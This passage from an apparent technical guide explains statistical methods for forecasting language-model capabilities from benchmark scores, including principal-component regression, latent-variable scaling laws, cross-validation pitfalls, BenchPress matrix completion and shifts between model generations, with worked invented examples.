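If ten benchmarks mostly measure the same few things, a forecaster can estimate those things and use them as predictors. The standard method is principal-component regression. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the overall size of the weights fixed. Each later component is defined the same way but must be uncorrelated with all earlier ones. The forecaster uses only the first few components as predictors.

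For the two correlated benchmarks, the first component is the shared direction and accounts for 97.5% of the variance. Keeping only this component multiplies the shared part by 1 and the difference by 0, whereas ridge multiplied them by 0.95 and 0.33. The table compares the methods on the same invented sample. The last two columns give the forecast, relative to the mean, for a model one standard deviation ahead on both benchmarks or on the first alone.

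| Method | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Ahead on both | Ahead on first only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 9 | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 4.85 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 4.85 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| One principal component | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The methods' forecasts agree for the ordinary model but range from 3 to 9 for the unusual one, and the old data provide little basis for choosing among them.

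*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this approach to language models. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it, usually computing power. Researchers normally fit one by training several models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that others had already trained, hence "observational".

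They started with 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming, mathematics and languages other than English. When the target was arithmetic, they left out the mathematics benchmark to avoid making the task trivial.

Principal component analysis requires a complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of theirs and estimated those from the rest. Sparser tables like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's need a method designed for missing scores, such as BenchPress, which the next section covers.

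The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues called it general capability. The second put weight on mathematics and code, and the third mainly on programming. They then fitted a logistic curve to the target, expressed as a score from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{y}_m = \frac{h}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1S_{m1}+\beta_2S_{m2}+\beta_3S_{m3})}}$$

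Here S_m1 to S_m3 are model m's three component scores, and h is the ceiling of the curve, which was restricted to between 0.8 and 1 and estimated as 1 in most cases. With h = 1, raising the sum in the inner brackets from −4 to −2 raises the forecast from 2% to 12%, and raising it from −2 to 0 raises the forecast to 50%. A target can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even if its relation to general capability doesn't change.

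Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmarks, so the three coefficients can be converted back into a weight for every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues did this for two tests of models as agents on multi-step tasks, and the programming benchmark had a large weight in both. These weights are steadier than a separate coefficient for each benchmark would be, but partly because the method restricts them to combinations of three fixed patterns. They are weak evidence that programming skill in particular causes success on the target.

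Training compute is used only at the end, to make the results easier to interpret. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an in-sample R² above 0.9, but some families were more capable than others at the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore convert any model's capability into the compute that a model from the Llama-2 family would have needed to match it. The forecast doesn't use this conversion, so the method also works for models like GPT-4 whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

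### What three factors gain and lose

The gain is largest when few models have taken the expensive test. With 12 models, Stein's formula multiplies the unexplained share of variance by about 20 when eight benchmarks are used as separate predictors, and by about 2.1 when three components are used instead. The difference is large, although these figures are only a guide for a logistic curve.

Twelve models may in fact be enough. Ruan and colleagues looked for the subset of families whose component scores would, in theory, give the smallest average prediction error. The calculation uses only the component scores, so a forecaster can do it before running the expensive test on anything. Twelve models chosen this way gave roughly the same forecasts as the full set of 47 they had used for fitting, and did much better than random choices. For a forecaster who can afford only a dozen studies with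 human participants, this is probably one of the more useful results in the paper. (The targets were scores on mathematics problems, however, not dangerous capabilities.)

The analyst also calculates the components without looking at the target, which avoids the inflation caused by searching for good predictors. Ruan and colleagues still did a milder form of search, choosing three components partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments.

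Principal-component regression chooses its components without using the target, which is also a weakness. A component that accounts for 2% of the variance in ordinary benchmarks might account for much more of the variance in a test of, say, virology troubleshooting. Principal-component regression would still discard that component, while ridge regression would keep a fraction of it.

### Family, measurement error and size

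Two later works replace principal components with explicit statistical models of how a capability produces a benchmark score. The capability is a "latent variable", meaning nobody observes it directly.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, concentrate on model families. In their equation, model i in family l has a set of skills

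$$\theta_i^{(l)} = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top}x_i^{(l)}$$

where x holds the logarithms of the model's size and its amount of training data, plus their product, and α_l is whatever the family's members share beyond that. Ruan and colleagues' data show why this term is needed. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained partly on synthetic text, solved 49% of the problems on the programming benchmark HumanEval. The largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 30%.

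Cai and colleagues treat the family effects as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. This is another form of shrinkage, towards the average family instead of towards zero slope. In the simplest linear version, if family effects vary as much as models do within a family, the estimate for a family with one known model moves halfway to the average, and the estimate for a family with four moves a fifth of the way. Unlike the earlier formulas, this approach does not treat models from the same family as independent cases.

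Each benchmark score then depends on the skills through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. Scores scatter around this curve by an amount that can differ between benchmarks. With 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, Cai and colleagues settled on four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Mathematics depended more on the amount of training data than on model size, while common sense depended more on size. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different strengths, which would not show up in a single capability number.

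For an out-of-sample comparison, they predicted the benchmark scores of about ten withheld models. The errors below are averages over the 12 benchmarks.

| Method | Mean absolute error, points |
|---|---|
| Training compute only | 14.2 |
| Size, training data and their product | 11.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, four skills | 7.1 |
| Sloth, a similar latent-skill method (best of eight versions) | 5.9 |
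| Training compute plus a constant for each family | 4.8 |

Accounting for model family clearly helps. The latent skills are harder to defend on this evidence, because a much simpler regression with one constant per family did better. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their method is easier to interpret, which is a fair reason to prefer it for scientific work but not for forecasting.

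The table also leaves unclear how well the methods would predict the scores of a new family. According to the description of the test, Cai and colleagues left the test models' families out of the training data. But a regression cannot estimate a constant for a family it has never seen, so it is unclear what the winning method was using. They also criticise Ruan and colleagues' method for weak predictions but don't include it in the comparison. A direct comparison would have been awkward, because their own method predicts from size and training data, while Ruan and colleagues' method predicts from other benchmark scores.

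Cai and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals for the withheld models, this time with smaller models from the same families in the training data. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most of their width came from the scatter of scores around the curve, not from errors in the estimated coefficients. If that is right, adding more models to the training data would narrow the intervals only a little.

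Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, uses a model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some error at each benchmark. Principal components, by contrast, treat all the variance in the scores as capability, including variance from mislabelled answers or from test questions that leaked into the training data. Psychologists' factor models allow for such errors but leave out model size. Size influences language models' scores so much that the main "capability" the factor models find may be little more than the number of parameters.

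A stand-in for model size will mislead forecasters once developers find other ways to improve models. Kearns reports that his capability estimates predicted benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This is encouraging for predicting scores on new tests, but predicting a new generation of models is a different problem. Both latent-variable methods also require the size of each model, which leading developers often keep secret, so the developers themselves are best placed to use these methods.

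### Underprediction of the strongest models

Shrinkage lowers the average error by accepting a bias towards the mean of the old models. Suppose the true slope is 1.0, so the target rises by one point for every point on the benchmark, and shrinkage reduces the estimated slope to 0.9. A model 30 points above the training mean on the benchmark should score 30 points above the mean target, but the forecast is 3 points too low, at 27 above. Forecasts for models below the mean are too high, so the errors balance across the old models. A new generation is usually above the mean on nearly every benchmark, so its forecasts tend to be too low.

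Even so, shrinkage can be worth it. If the slope has a standard error of 0.3, the least-squares forecast for that model will typically be off by 9 points, in either direction. Multiplying every estimated slope by 0.9 reduces the typical error to about 8.6 points, including the bias. If the standard error is only 0.1, the typical error goes up instead, from 3 points to 4. And in both cases the forecasts now lean low, which may be the worse direction for a dangerous capability. (For a rate of unsafe actions that falls as capability rises, the bias reverses, and the forecast for a strong model is too high.)

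Shrinkage is most likely to miss a specialised advance. Ridge with a penalty of 0.1 shrinks the coefficient along the shared direction of two near-duplicate benchmarks by only 5%, and by about 1% for ten, so a model that improves on everything at once would lose little of its predicted gain. If a model improves on one benchmark but not on its near-duplicate, ridge would remove much of the gain that least squares would predict, and principal-component regression could remove still more.

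Measurement error in the benchmark scores also shrinks the slope, even without a penalty. Suppose the old models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in them has a standard deviation of 2. Noise then accounts for 4/25 of the variance, so least squares will on average estimate a slope of 0.84 when the true slope is 1.0. The lower slope is right for predicting another model from the same population, because an unusually high score is probably partly luck, but it is too low for a new generation whose scores are all high because the models are better.

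Ordinary cross-validation won't reveal the problem, because it chooses the penalty that works best for typical old models. A forecaster can instead withhold the strongest or most recent models when choosing λ, and check whether the errors on them are mostly in one direction. Ruan and colleagues tested their method similarly, by fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. A forecaster can also easily publish the unshrunk forecast next to the shrunk one. If the two are far apart, the forecast depends heavily on the penalty, and the expensive test is probably worth running early.

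## Tests on randomly withheld models and scores

Cross-validation needs fewer assumptions about where the data came from than correction formulas do, because it measures prediction error directly. The analyst hides some of the known targets, fits the regression without them, and compares its forecasts with the hidden values.

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the models into k groups of about equal size, called folds, usually five or ten. The analyst withholds the first fold, fits the regression to the other models, predicts the withheld targets, and repeats this for every other fold. Each model gets one forecast, from an equation fitted without its target, and the analyst calculates a typical error or an R² from all the forecasts together. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case in which every fold is a single model.

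Each round of cross-validation fits the regression to fewer models than the final fit will use, so cross-validation done properly tends to overstate the final regression's error. The overstatement can be large in small tables. With 20 models and 10 benchmarks, five-fold cross-validation fits each equation to only 16 models. Under the assumptions of Stein's formula, this makes the expected squared error 57% higher than for an equation fitted to all 20. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits each equation to 19 models and overstates the squared error by only 8%. With 200 models and the same 10 benchmarks, five-fold cross-validation overstates it by less than 2%.

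### The leave-one-out shortcut

Leave-one-out seems to require n separate regressions, but with ordinary least squares one is enough. The error on a withheld model is

$$y_i-\hat{y}_{(i)}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

where ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the forecast from an equation fitted without model i, eᵢ is the model's ordinary residual, and hᵢ is its leverage. Leverage is the number of points by which a model's own estimate would rise if its target rose by one point and the analyst refitted the equation. With a single benchmark,

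$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

Leverage depends only on the benchmark scores, and models far from the average have the most.

The shortcut can be derived by first replacing model i's target with ŷ₍ᵢ₎, the prediction from the line fitted to the other models. Model i then lies exactly on that line, so refitting with it included leaves the line unchanged. Restoring the real target changes it by yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎ and moves the model's estimate by hᵢ times that amount. The ordinary residual is the rest of the change, (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎).

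Model E, one of the five invented models from the first section, has a benchmark score of 60, so its leverage is 1/5 + 400/1,000 = 0.6. Its residual is −3, so its withheld residual is −3/0.4 = −7.5. Refitting without E confirms this. The slope rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and the forecast for E is 27.5, which is 7.5 above its actual value of 20.

| Model | Residual | Leverage | Withheld residual |
|---|---|---|---|
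| A | −2 | 0.6 | −5.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 5.71 |
| C | −5 | 0.2 | −6.25 |
| D | 6 | 0.3 | 8.57 |
| E | −3 | 0.6 | −7.50 |

Model E has the second-smallest residual when the line is fitted to all five models, but the second-largest when each model is withheld in turn, because E had pulled the line towards itself. Withholding the models raises the root mean squared error from 4.2 to 6.7 points. R² falls from 0.64 to 0.42 if the baseline is the mean of the four models used in each round. It falls to 0.09 if the baseline is the mean of all five, but that baseline is unfair because it includes the value being predicted.

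The leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, counting the constant. With 20 models and 10 benchmarks, they average 11/20, or 0.55. If they were all equal, every residual would grow by a factor of 1/0.45, and the squared errors would grow about fivefold. An unexplained share of 20% would become 99%, which is close to the answer from Stein's formula.

### Choosing predictors before splitting

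Cross-validation gives a falsely good result if the analyst uses the withheld targets anywhere in building the regression. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give a well-known example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They generated 50 cases, half in each of two classes, with 5,000 random predictors unrelated to the class, so no method could achieve an error rate below 50% on new cases. They picked the 100 predictors most correlated with the class across all 50 cases, and only then cross-validated a classifier that gives each case the class of its nearest neighbour. Over 50 simulations, the cross-validated error rate averaged 3%.

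The classifier was trained without the classes of the withheld cases, but those classes had already been used to select the 100 predictors. Some predictors were selected because they happened to match the cases that were later withheld.

The same thing can happen with a table of AI benchmarks. In the earlier example of 20 models and 50 noise benchmarks, the best benchmark typically had an in-sample R² of 0.29. Applying leave-one-out to that benchmark alone gives an R² of about 0.2, although the equation would predict new models slightly less accurately than the mean would. To get a realistic figure, the analyst has to repeat the search in every round, using only the 19 remaining models to choose the best of the 50 benchmarks.

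The same applies to every choice that depends on the targets, including the ridge penalty, the number of components and the decision to drop an outlier. Nested cross-validation makes these choices in an inner loop and measures error in an outer one. With 20 models in five outer folds, for example, the analyst sets aside four models in each outer round, runs a separate cross-validation within the other 16 to choose the penalty, refits on all 16 with that penalty, and predicts the four. The penalty, or even the set of benchmarks, may differ between rounds, so the resulting error describes the whole procedure, including the search, rather than one particular equation.

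### Siblings in the training data

Random folds also usually leave the other versions of a withheld model in the training data, and their scores may make the withheld scores much easier to predict.

Suppose that, after accounting for benchmark scores, the remaining variation in the targets comes from a family effect with a standard deviation of 6 points and differences between individual models with a standard deviation of 3 points. A regression that estimates family effects would have a typical error of about 3.3 points on a new model from a family with four known models, and 6.7 points on a model from an unknown family. Random folds usually leave other models from the same family in the training data, so their error estimate for a well-populated family would be close to 3.3 points.

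Leave-one-family-out cross-validation avoids this by withholding a whole family in each fold. It suits a regulator assessing a new company's first model, which has no siblings in the data. It is less suitable for a developer predicting the next size of its own model, because that forecast can use the siblings' scores. Withholding families also makes the error estimate less precise, because a table contains fewer families than models.

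The boundaries of a family can also be unclear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1. The table also includes R1 and several Llama models, so withholding only the DeepSeek family or only the Llama family would leave a closely related model in the training data.

### An early test with harder and harder splits

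In an early study of language models, scores looked easy to predict when the data were split at random. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. The results covered 313 tasks and 51 models in six families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. They predicted each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

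With random ten-fold cross-validation, the two best methods, a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, had an out-of-sample R² above 0.95 and a root mean squared error below 0.05. But a random split puts very similar results in both the training and test sets. To predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples, a method could often use the same model's scores on that task with one and three examples.

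The R² also compares the forecasts with a single constant for all 313 tasks. Predicting that some tasks are easier than others therefore raises a method's R², even if the method can't predict which models will do well on a given task. Ye and colleagues calculated R² separately for each task and found that they could predict some tasks only poorly.

They then made the splits harder. In one, they kept all the results for a model on a task together, whatever the number of worked examples. In another, they kept together all sizes of a family on a task. In the hardest, they withheld every result for a chosen set of families on a chosen set of tasks. R² fell to 0.86, so the unexplained share of variance rose from 5% to 14%. Overestimates were a common error, and several predicted a sudden jump in ability that did not happen.

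Even the hardest split was fairly easy, because the training data included the withheld families on other tasks and the withheld tasks with other families. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested interpolation, meaning new combinations of things already in the data. They also found that larger models were harder to predict, so forecasts may be less accurate for the next model, which is usually stronger.

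Their search for a small set of informative tasks combined nesting with family splits. They wanted tasks whose scores would best predict a new family's scores on the remaining tasks. They averaged the test results over all 30 ways to pick one of the six families for development and another for the final test. A set of eight tasks found by trying 5,000 random sets did as well as BIG-bench Hard, a popular set of 24. However, the nesting was incomplete because, to save computing time, they scored the candidate sets on only one development family, which was also the test family in five of the 30 rounds.

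### Filling gaps in a sparse table

The BIG-bench models are several generations old. For recent models, the most thorough test on withheld scores is of BenchPress, a method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Missing scores in that table make ordinary multiple regression difficult. To regress one benchmark on three others, an analyst needs models with scores on all four, and even two benchmarks often have only a handful of models in common. With five models and three predictors, Stein's formula can't be used because it requires dividing by zero.

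Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided joint regression for this reason. One of the alternatives they tested fits a separate one-predictor regression for each related benchmark and averages the forecasts, giving more weight to those with a higher R². Where it produced a forecast, it was about as accurate as BenchPress, but it produced none for roughly 15% to 20% of the withheld scores because too few models had scores on both benchmarks.

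BenchPress instead assumes that the table has a simple structure. It first puts percentage scores on a logit scale, log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the ends so that the gap between 95% and 98% counts for more than the gap between 50% and 53%. It then standardises each benchmark. After these steps, the forecast for model m on benchmark b is

$$\hat{x}_{mb}=\bar{x}_m+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

Here x̄ₘ is the model's average on the benchmarks it has been tested on, the two u values describe the model, and the two v values describe the benchmark. A table built from two such products has rank 2, meaning it needs only two patterns. The products raise or lower the forecast for particular combinations of model and benchmark. If a model averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the products add up to −0.2 for some benchmark, the forecast is 0.6. If that benchmark has a mean of zero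 and a standard deviation of one on the logit scale, this converts to a score of about 65%, compared with 69% without the adjustment.

BenchPress has to estimate both the u values and the v values, so it alternates between them. It starts with random v values and fits each model's u values by ridge regression on that model's known scores. It then holds the u values fixed, fits each benchmark's v values the same way, and repeats both steps. The final forecast averages ten runs with different random starts. BenchPress fits a total of 434 u and v values to 2,604 known scores, and a model doesn't need to have taken any particular benchmark.

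Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding a random half of each model's known scores, fitting the method to the rest, and comparing its forecasts with the hidden scores. They did this for three splits with each of ten random seeds.

| Method | Median absolute error, points | Share of hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |
| Separate one-predictor regressions | 4.7 | 79% |
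| Each benchmark's mean | 10.0 | 100% |

An error of 4.6 points is less than half the error from guessing the benchmark's mean, and about as large as the shift a different test harness can cause. That is accurate enough for many purposes. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

Half the errors were larger than 4.6 points, however, and the median doesn't reflect how much larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose it because a few big misses would dominate the mean. The median is reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but someone forecasting a dangerous capability cares a lot about the big misses. The error for individual models varied about 40-fold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a second method that estimates how reliable each forecast is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree.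 Among the fifth of forecasts it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

The result also holds on other tables. In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated their table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the median error was 4.4 points. On scores from HELM, a public leaderboard run under one set of rules, the median error was 2.9 points. Guessing each benchmark's median gave 4.1 points, so much of the low error on HELM comes from scores that were easy to guess.

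### Leakage in the BenchPress tests

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared hundreds of configurations, so the best result could have been due to chance. To check, they chose settings by nested cross-validation, using only scores from each round's training data. The configuration they adopted had the lowest validation error of the 203 that could predict every cell. The next-best configurations differed from it by no more than a few hundredths of a point in error on the hidden scores, so a lucky choice among them can't have changed the result much.

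They also report that five benchmarks are enough to recover the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.9 points. This result is less reliable than their others because they chose the five by trying candidates on the same table they used to calculate the error, and they counted the five revealed scores as forecasts with zero error. They say themselves that the figure measures how well a few benchmarks can reconstruct the current table, and is not an estimate for new models.

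The search for related benchmarks has a similar problem. For almost every benchmark, they found another with a correlation of at least 0.85, and the median of these best correlations was 0.97. Some rest on as few as five shared models. With five models, two unrelated columns of noise reach 0.85 in one direction or the other about 7% of the time, and each benchmark had many possible partners. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a test of economically valuable work and a test of web search, whose correlation of 0.99 comes from five leading models. (The weakest best match, at 0.62, was for a suite of safety tests, which may be closer to the targets that matter most here.)

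GPT-5.5 predicted the same hidden scores from those of five similar models, with a median error of 3.5 points when it was given the real names of models and benchmarks and 4.7 when the names were hidden. Some of the difference may come from general knowledge about the models, but GPT-5.5 may also have seen the actual scores in training, which would be a different kind of leak. The same problem could affect any test of a language model forecaster on published results.

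Removing all other models from the target model's developer did not clearly increase BenchPress's error, although one of the two statistical tests came close to the threshold (p = 0.011 against a cut-off of 0.01). Removing every model whose scores closely tracked the target's, from any developer, did increase it. BenchPress therefore relies on having similar models in the table, whoever made them, and leaving out one developer's models would not be enough to test it on an unusual model.

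Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed the newest 17 models as a block and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Using two patterns (rank 2) still gave the best forecasts on the logit scale. This is good evidence that the choice of rank 2 didn't depend on copying scores from recent sibling models, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were.

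Even a clean split can hide only published scores. Developers choose which results to report, and popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in the table. Unpublished scores tend to involve obscure benchmarks, or tests that developers preferred not to run or publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that removing three-quarters of a benchmark's remaining training scores made its hidden scores harder to predict. An expensive test of dangerous capabilities would usually have few scores, so the prediction error for it would probably be larger than 4.6 points.

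### Withholding whole models

BenchPress typically predicts a model's hidden scores from a good number of its other scores, but a developer with a new model may have only a few. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this situation more directly in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. They divided the models into ten folds and removed all scores for one fold at a time. They then revealed between 1 and 15 scores for each withheld model and predicted the rest. They chose which benchmarks to reveal using only the remaining models, so the withheld models' scores did not affect the choice.

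Their method, MatrixFormer, is a neural network that they trained on over a million artificial tables with missing cells and applied to a real table without further training. They compared it with a ridge regression that predicts each unknown score from the revealed ones, using the correlations between benchmarks. The errors below are root mean squared errors with 15 benchmarks selected, in units of each benchmark's standard deviation across the remaining models.

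| Table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 school and professional subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| MTEB, tests of text-search models | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Merged, nine collections combined | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Early version of the BenchPress table | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.91 | 1.18 |

When nearly all the scores are present, ridge regression predicts as well as the neural network or slightly better. The MMLU subjects are also parts of one exam, scored the same way, so it is not surprising that scores on some predict scores on others.

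The early BenchPress table is the most relevant of the four because it contains leading models and a variety of benchmarks, and the results on it are the worst. Ridge regression was barely better than guessing each benchmark's mean. MatrixFormer did better, but its errors imply an out-of-sample R² of only about 0.4 against that mean, which looks much less impressive than a median error of 4.6 points. The two results are compatible because root mean squared error gives great weight to large misses, the early table was smaller, and selecting 15 benchmarks often revealed fewer than 15 scores. But they suggest that the median error makes the predictions look more reliable than they are.

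Benchmarks with few scores can also cause large errors. In one fold of the merged table, a benchmark chosen for its usefulness had scores for only two of the models that were not withheld. A withheld model scored 15 standard deviations above the mean of those two, and the ridge regression's error on the whole fold roughly doubled.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at results on their test data while developing MatrixFormer, so the test was not blind. They also don't describe grouping models by family or release date. If a withheld model has one other model from its family in the early BenchPress table, random folds will leave that other model in the training data about nine times out of ten.

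### Why random withholding does not test a new generation

In all of these designs, the withheld models come from the same period as the models used for fitting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 84 models were released between January 2024 and April 2026. When they hide a score from mid-2025, the training data still contain models from 2026, which a forecaster in mid-2025 would not have had.

In the invented example, the equation fitted to models A to E underestimated all three later models, F, G and H. If an analyst instead applies leave-one-out to all eight models, the withheld residuals for F, G and H are 3.3, 9.6 and −6.4. The typical error on them falls from 10.7 points to 6.9, and the forecasts no longer all err in the same direction. The R² for all eight models is 0.84. Nothing in these results would show the analyst that a regression fitted before F, G and H came out would have underestimated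 all three.

When G is withheld, the training data still includes F and H, which provide evidence that models of that period do better than the old line predicts. Adding more folds, nesting them or using a better method of filling in missing scores would not change this. Leave-one-family-out cross-validation would not necessarily change it either, because other families from the same period would remain in the training data.

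Random withholding is still the right test for some practical questions. If several comparable models have already taken an expensive test, a developer can reasonably use these methods to estimate what another model of the same kind would score and decide whether to run the test first or last. The first model of a new generation has no comparable models, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a separate test using only models released before each target.

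## Why the relation can change between generations

The first model of a new generation can be hard to predict even if the relation between benchmarks and target has not changed, because its benchmark scores usually lie some way from those of the old models and the forecaster has only rough estimates of the coefficients. A correct regression accounts for this with a wider prediction interval. That interval does not account for a generation shift, in which the old equation no longer describes the new models, however precisely the forecaster has estimated it.

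The error in a forecast therefore has three parts:

$$y-\hat{y} = \text{scatter} + \text{coefficient error} + \text{generation shift}$$

The old data show how large the scatter and the coefficient error are likely to be. They contain no direct information about the shift.

### Distance from the old models

If the relation holds, the variance of the forecast error for a new model is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{D^2}{n-1}\right)$$

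where σ² is the variance around the ideal equation. The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for the error in the estimated average level, and the last term for the errors in the coefficients. D is the distance of the new model from the centre of the old ones. With one benchmark, D is just the number of standard deviations from the mean, and the formula is the one in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*. With several benchmarks, D allows for their correlations, so a gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks counts for more if the old models scored alike on both. (Statisticians call it the Mahalanobis distance.)

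Suppose there are 20 old models and ten benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of benchmarks. The old models have a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 in the direction where all ten scores rise together, but only 0.1 in every direction where the scores move apart. D² is the sum of the squared components of the new model's position along these directions, each divided by the variance in that direction.

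A model 3 standard deviations above the mean on all ten benchmarks has a squared length of 10 × 9 = 90, all of it in the shared direction, so D² is 90/9.1 = 9.9. A model 3 standard deviations above the mean on one benchmark and at the mean on the other nine has a squared length of 9. Only 0.9 of that is in the shared direction, and the other 8.1 is in directions where the old models hardly vary, so D² is 0.9/9.1 + 8.1/0.1 = 81.1.

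| New model | D² | Standard error, as a multiple of σ | 95% interval if σ is 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on all ten | 0 | 1.02 | ±19 |
| 3 up on all ten | 9.9 | 1.25 | ±23 |
| 3 up on one, average on the rest | 81.1 | 2.3 | ±42 |

An unusual mix of scores therefore requires a much longer extrapolation than uniformly high scores. A model one standard deviation above average on a single benchmark and average on the rest has a D² of 9.0, nearly as much as the model that is three standard deviations above average on every benchmark. That uniformly strong model is only slightly farther out than a typical old model, since the old models have an average D² of 9.5. Their average is this high because, with ten benchmarks, almost every model has an unusual combination of scores on some of them.

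Cross-validation would not distinguish these cases. Rohlfs (2022), in *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training*, points out that leave-one-out error describes only the average new case. He extends leverage to cases outside the fitted data, where it equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1) and, unlike the leverage of a fitted case, can exceed 1. The model with one outstanding score has a leverage of 4.3, compared with an average of 0.55 for the old models. In his simulations and in an application to brain scans, an error estimate based on this measure stayed accurate for test samples very different from the training data, while the leave-one-out estimate did not. A forecaster can calculate a new model's leverage as soon as its scores on the cheap benchmarks are available. But Rohlfs assumes that one equation holds for old and new cases alike, and does not study situations where it doesn't.

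The same formula helps to judge whether a past miss was a generation shift. The equation fitted to the invented models A to E was too low for F, G and H by 10 points on average. An unchanged relation could easily have produced this miss, because with only five old models the standard error of the average is 8 points. With 50 old models of the same spread and scatter, the standard error would have been 3.9 points, and the same miss would have been fairly strong evidence of a change.

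### A curve mistaken for a line

The formula also assumes that the equation has the right shape. Suppose the target follows the logistic curve from Ruan and colleagues' method, with a ceiling of 1, and three old models have inner sums of −4, −3 and −2. Their targets are about 2%, 5% and 12%. A straight line fits these three well, but it predicts 21% for a new model with a sum of 0, while the curve gives 50%.

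The relation has not changed here. The forecaster fitted a line to the flat end of a curve, and the error appeared only when a stronger model reached the steep part. People might well attribute the miss to a breakthrough in training, so it is worth refitting with a logistic curve first, although a few old models near the floor won't determine that curve very precisely either.

### A shift of 20 points that cross-validation misses

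An example without extrapolation or curvature can show the effect of a generation shift by itself. Suppose eight old models have benchmark scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, and targets of 7, 8, 13, 22, 27, 28, 33 and 42. Least squares gives a coefficient of 0.5 and a constant of zero. Every target is 2 points above or below the fitted line, and the in-sample R² is 0.97. The regression also predicts held-out old models well, with a typical error of 2.8 points in leave-one-out cross-validation and an R² of 0.96 (using the mean of the other seven models as the baseline each time).

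Suppose a new training method adds 20 points to the target at every benchmark score. Developers then release three new models, whose benchmark scores all fall within the range of earlier models.

| Benchmark | Forecast | 95% interval | Actual target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 24 to 36 | 52 | 22 |
| 70 | 35 | 29 to 41 | 53 | 18 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 to 47 | 60 | 20 |

The typical error is 20 points, about seven times the cross-validation estimate, and all three targets lie well outside their intervals. Cross-validation with random folds couldn't have detected this error, because every withheld model followed the old equation. With 800 old models instead of eight, the intervals would narrow to about 4 points either side of the same forecasts, but the typical error would still be 20 points.

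### New training methods

A training method changes the relation when it raises the target capability by more than the benchmark scores imply. For instance, reinforcement learning on long computer tasks might greatly improve a model's score on a cyber-attack test without changing its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The regression still works if the method raises both along the line fitted to earlier models.

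The best measurements of such changes use training compute or model size as the predictor instead of benchmark scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models with published weights to estimate, for each amount of compute, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period exceeded it. Most periods were three months long. They compared periods only at amounts of compute that occurred in both, so the comparison required no extrapolation.

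On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is encouraging, but a two-point difference could mean that 4% of models exceeded the boundary, twice the intended share. Three months is also a short time for training methods to change. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, too many of the newer models exceeded the boundary in the earliest comparison.

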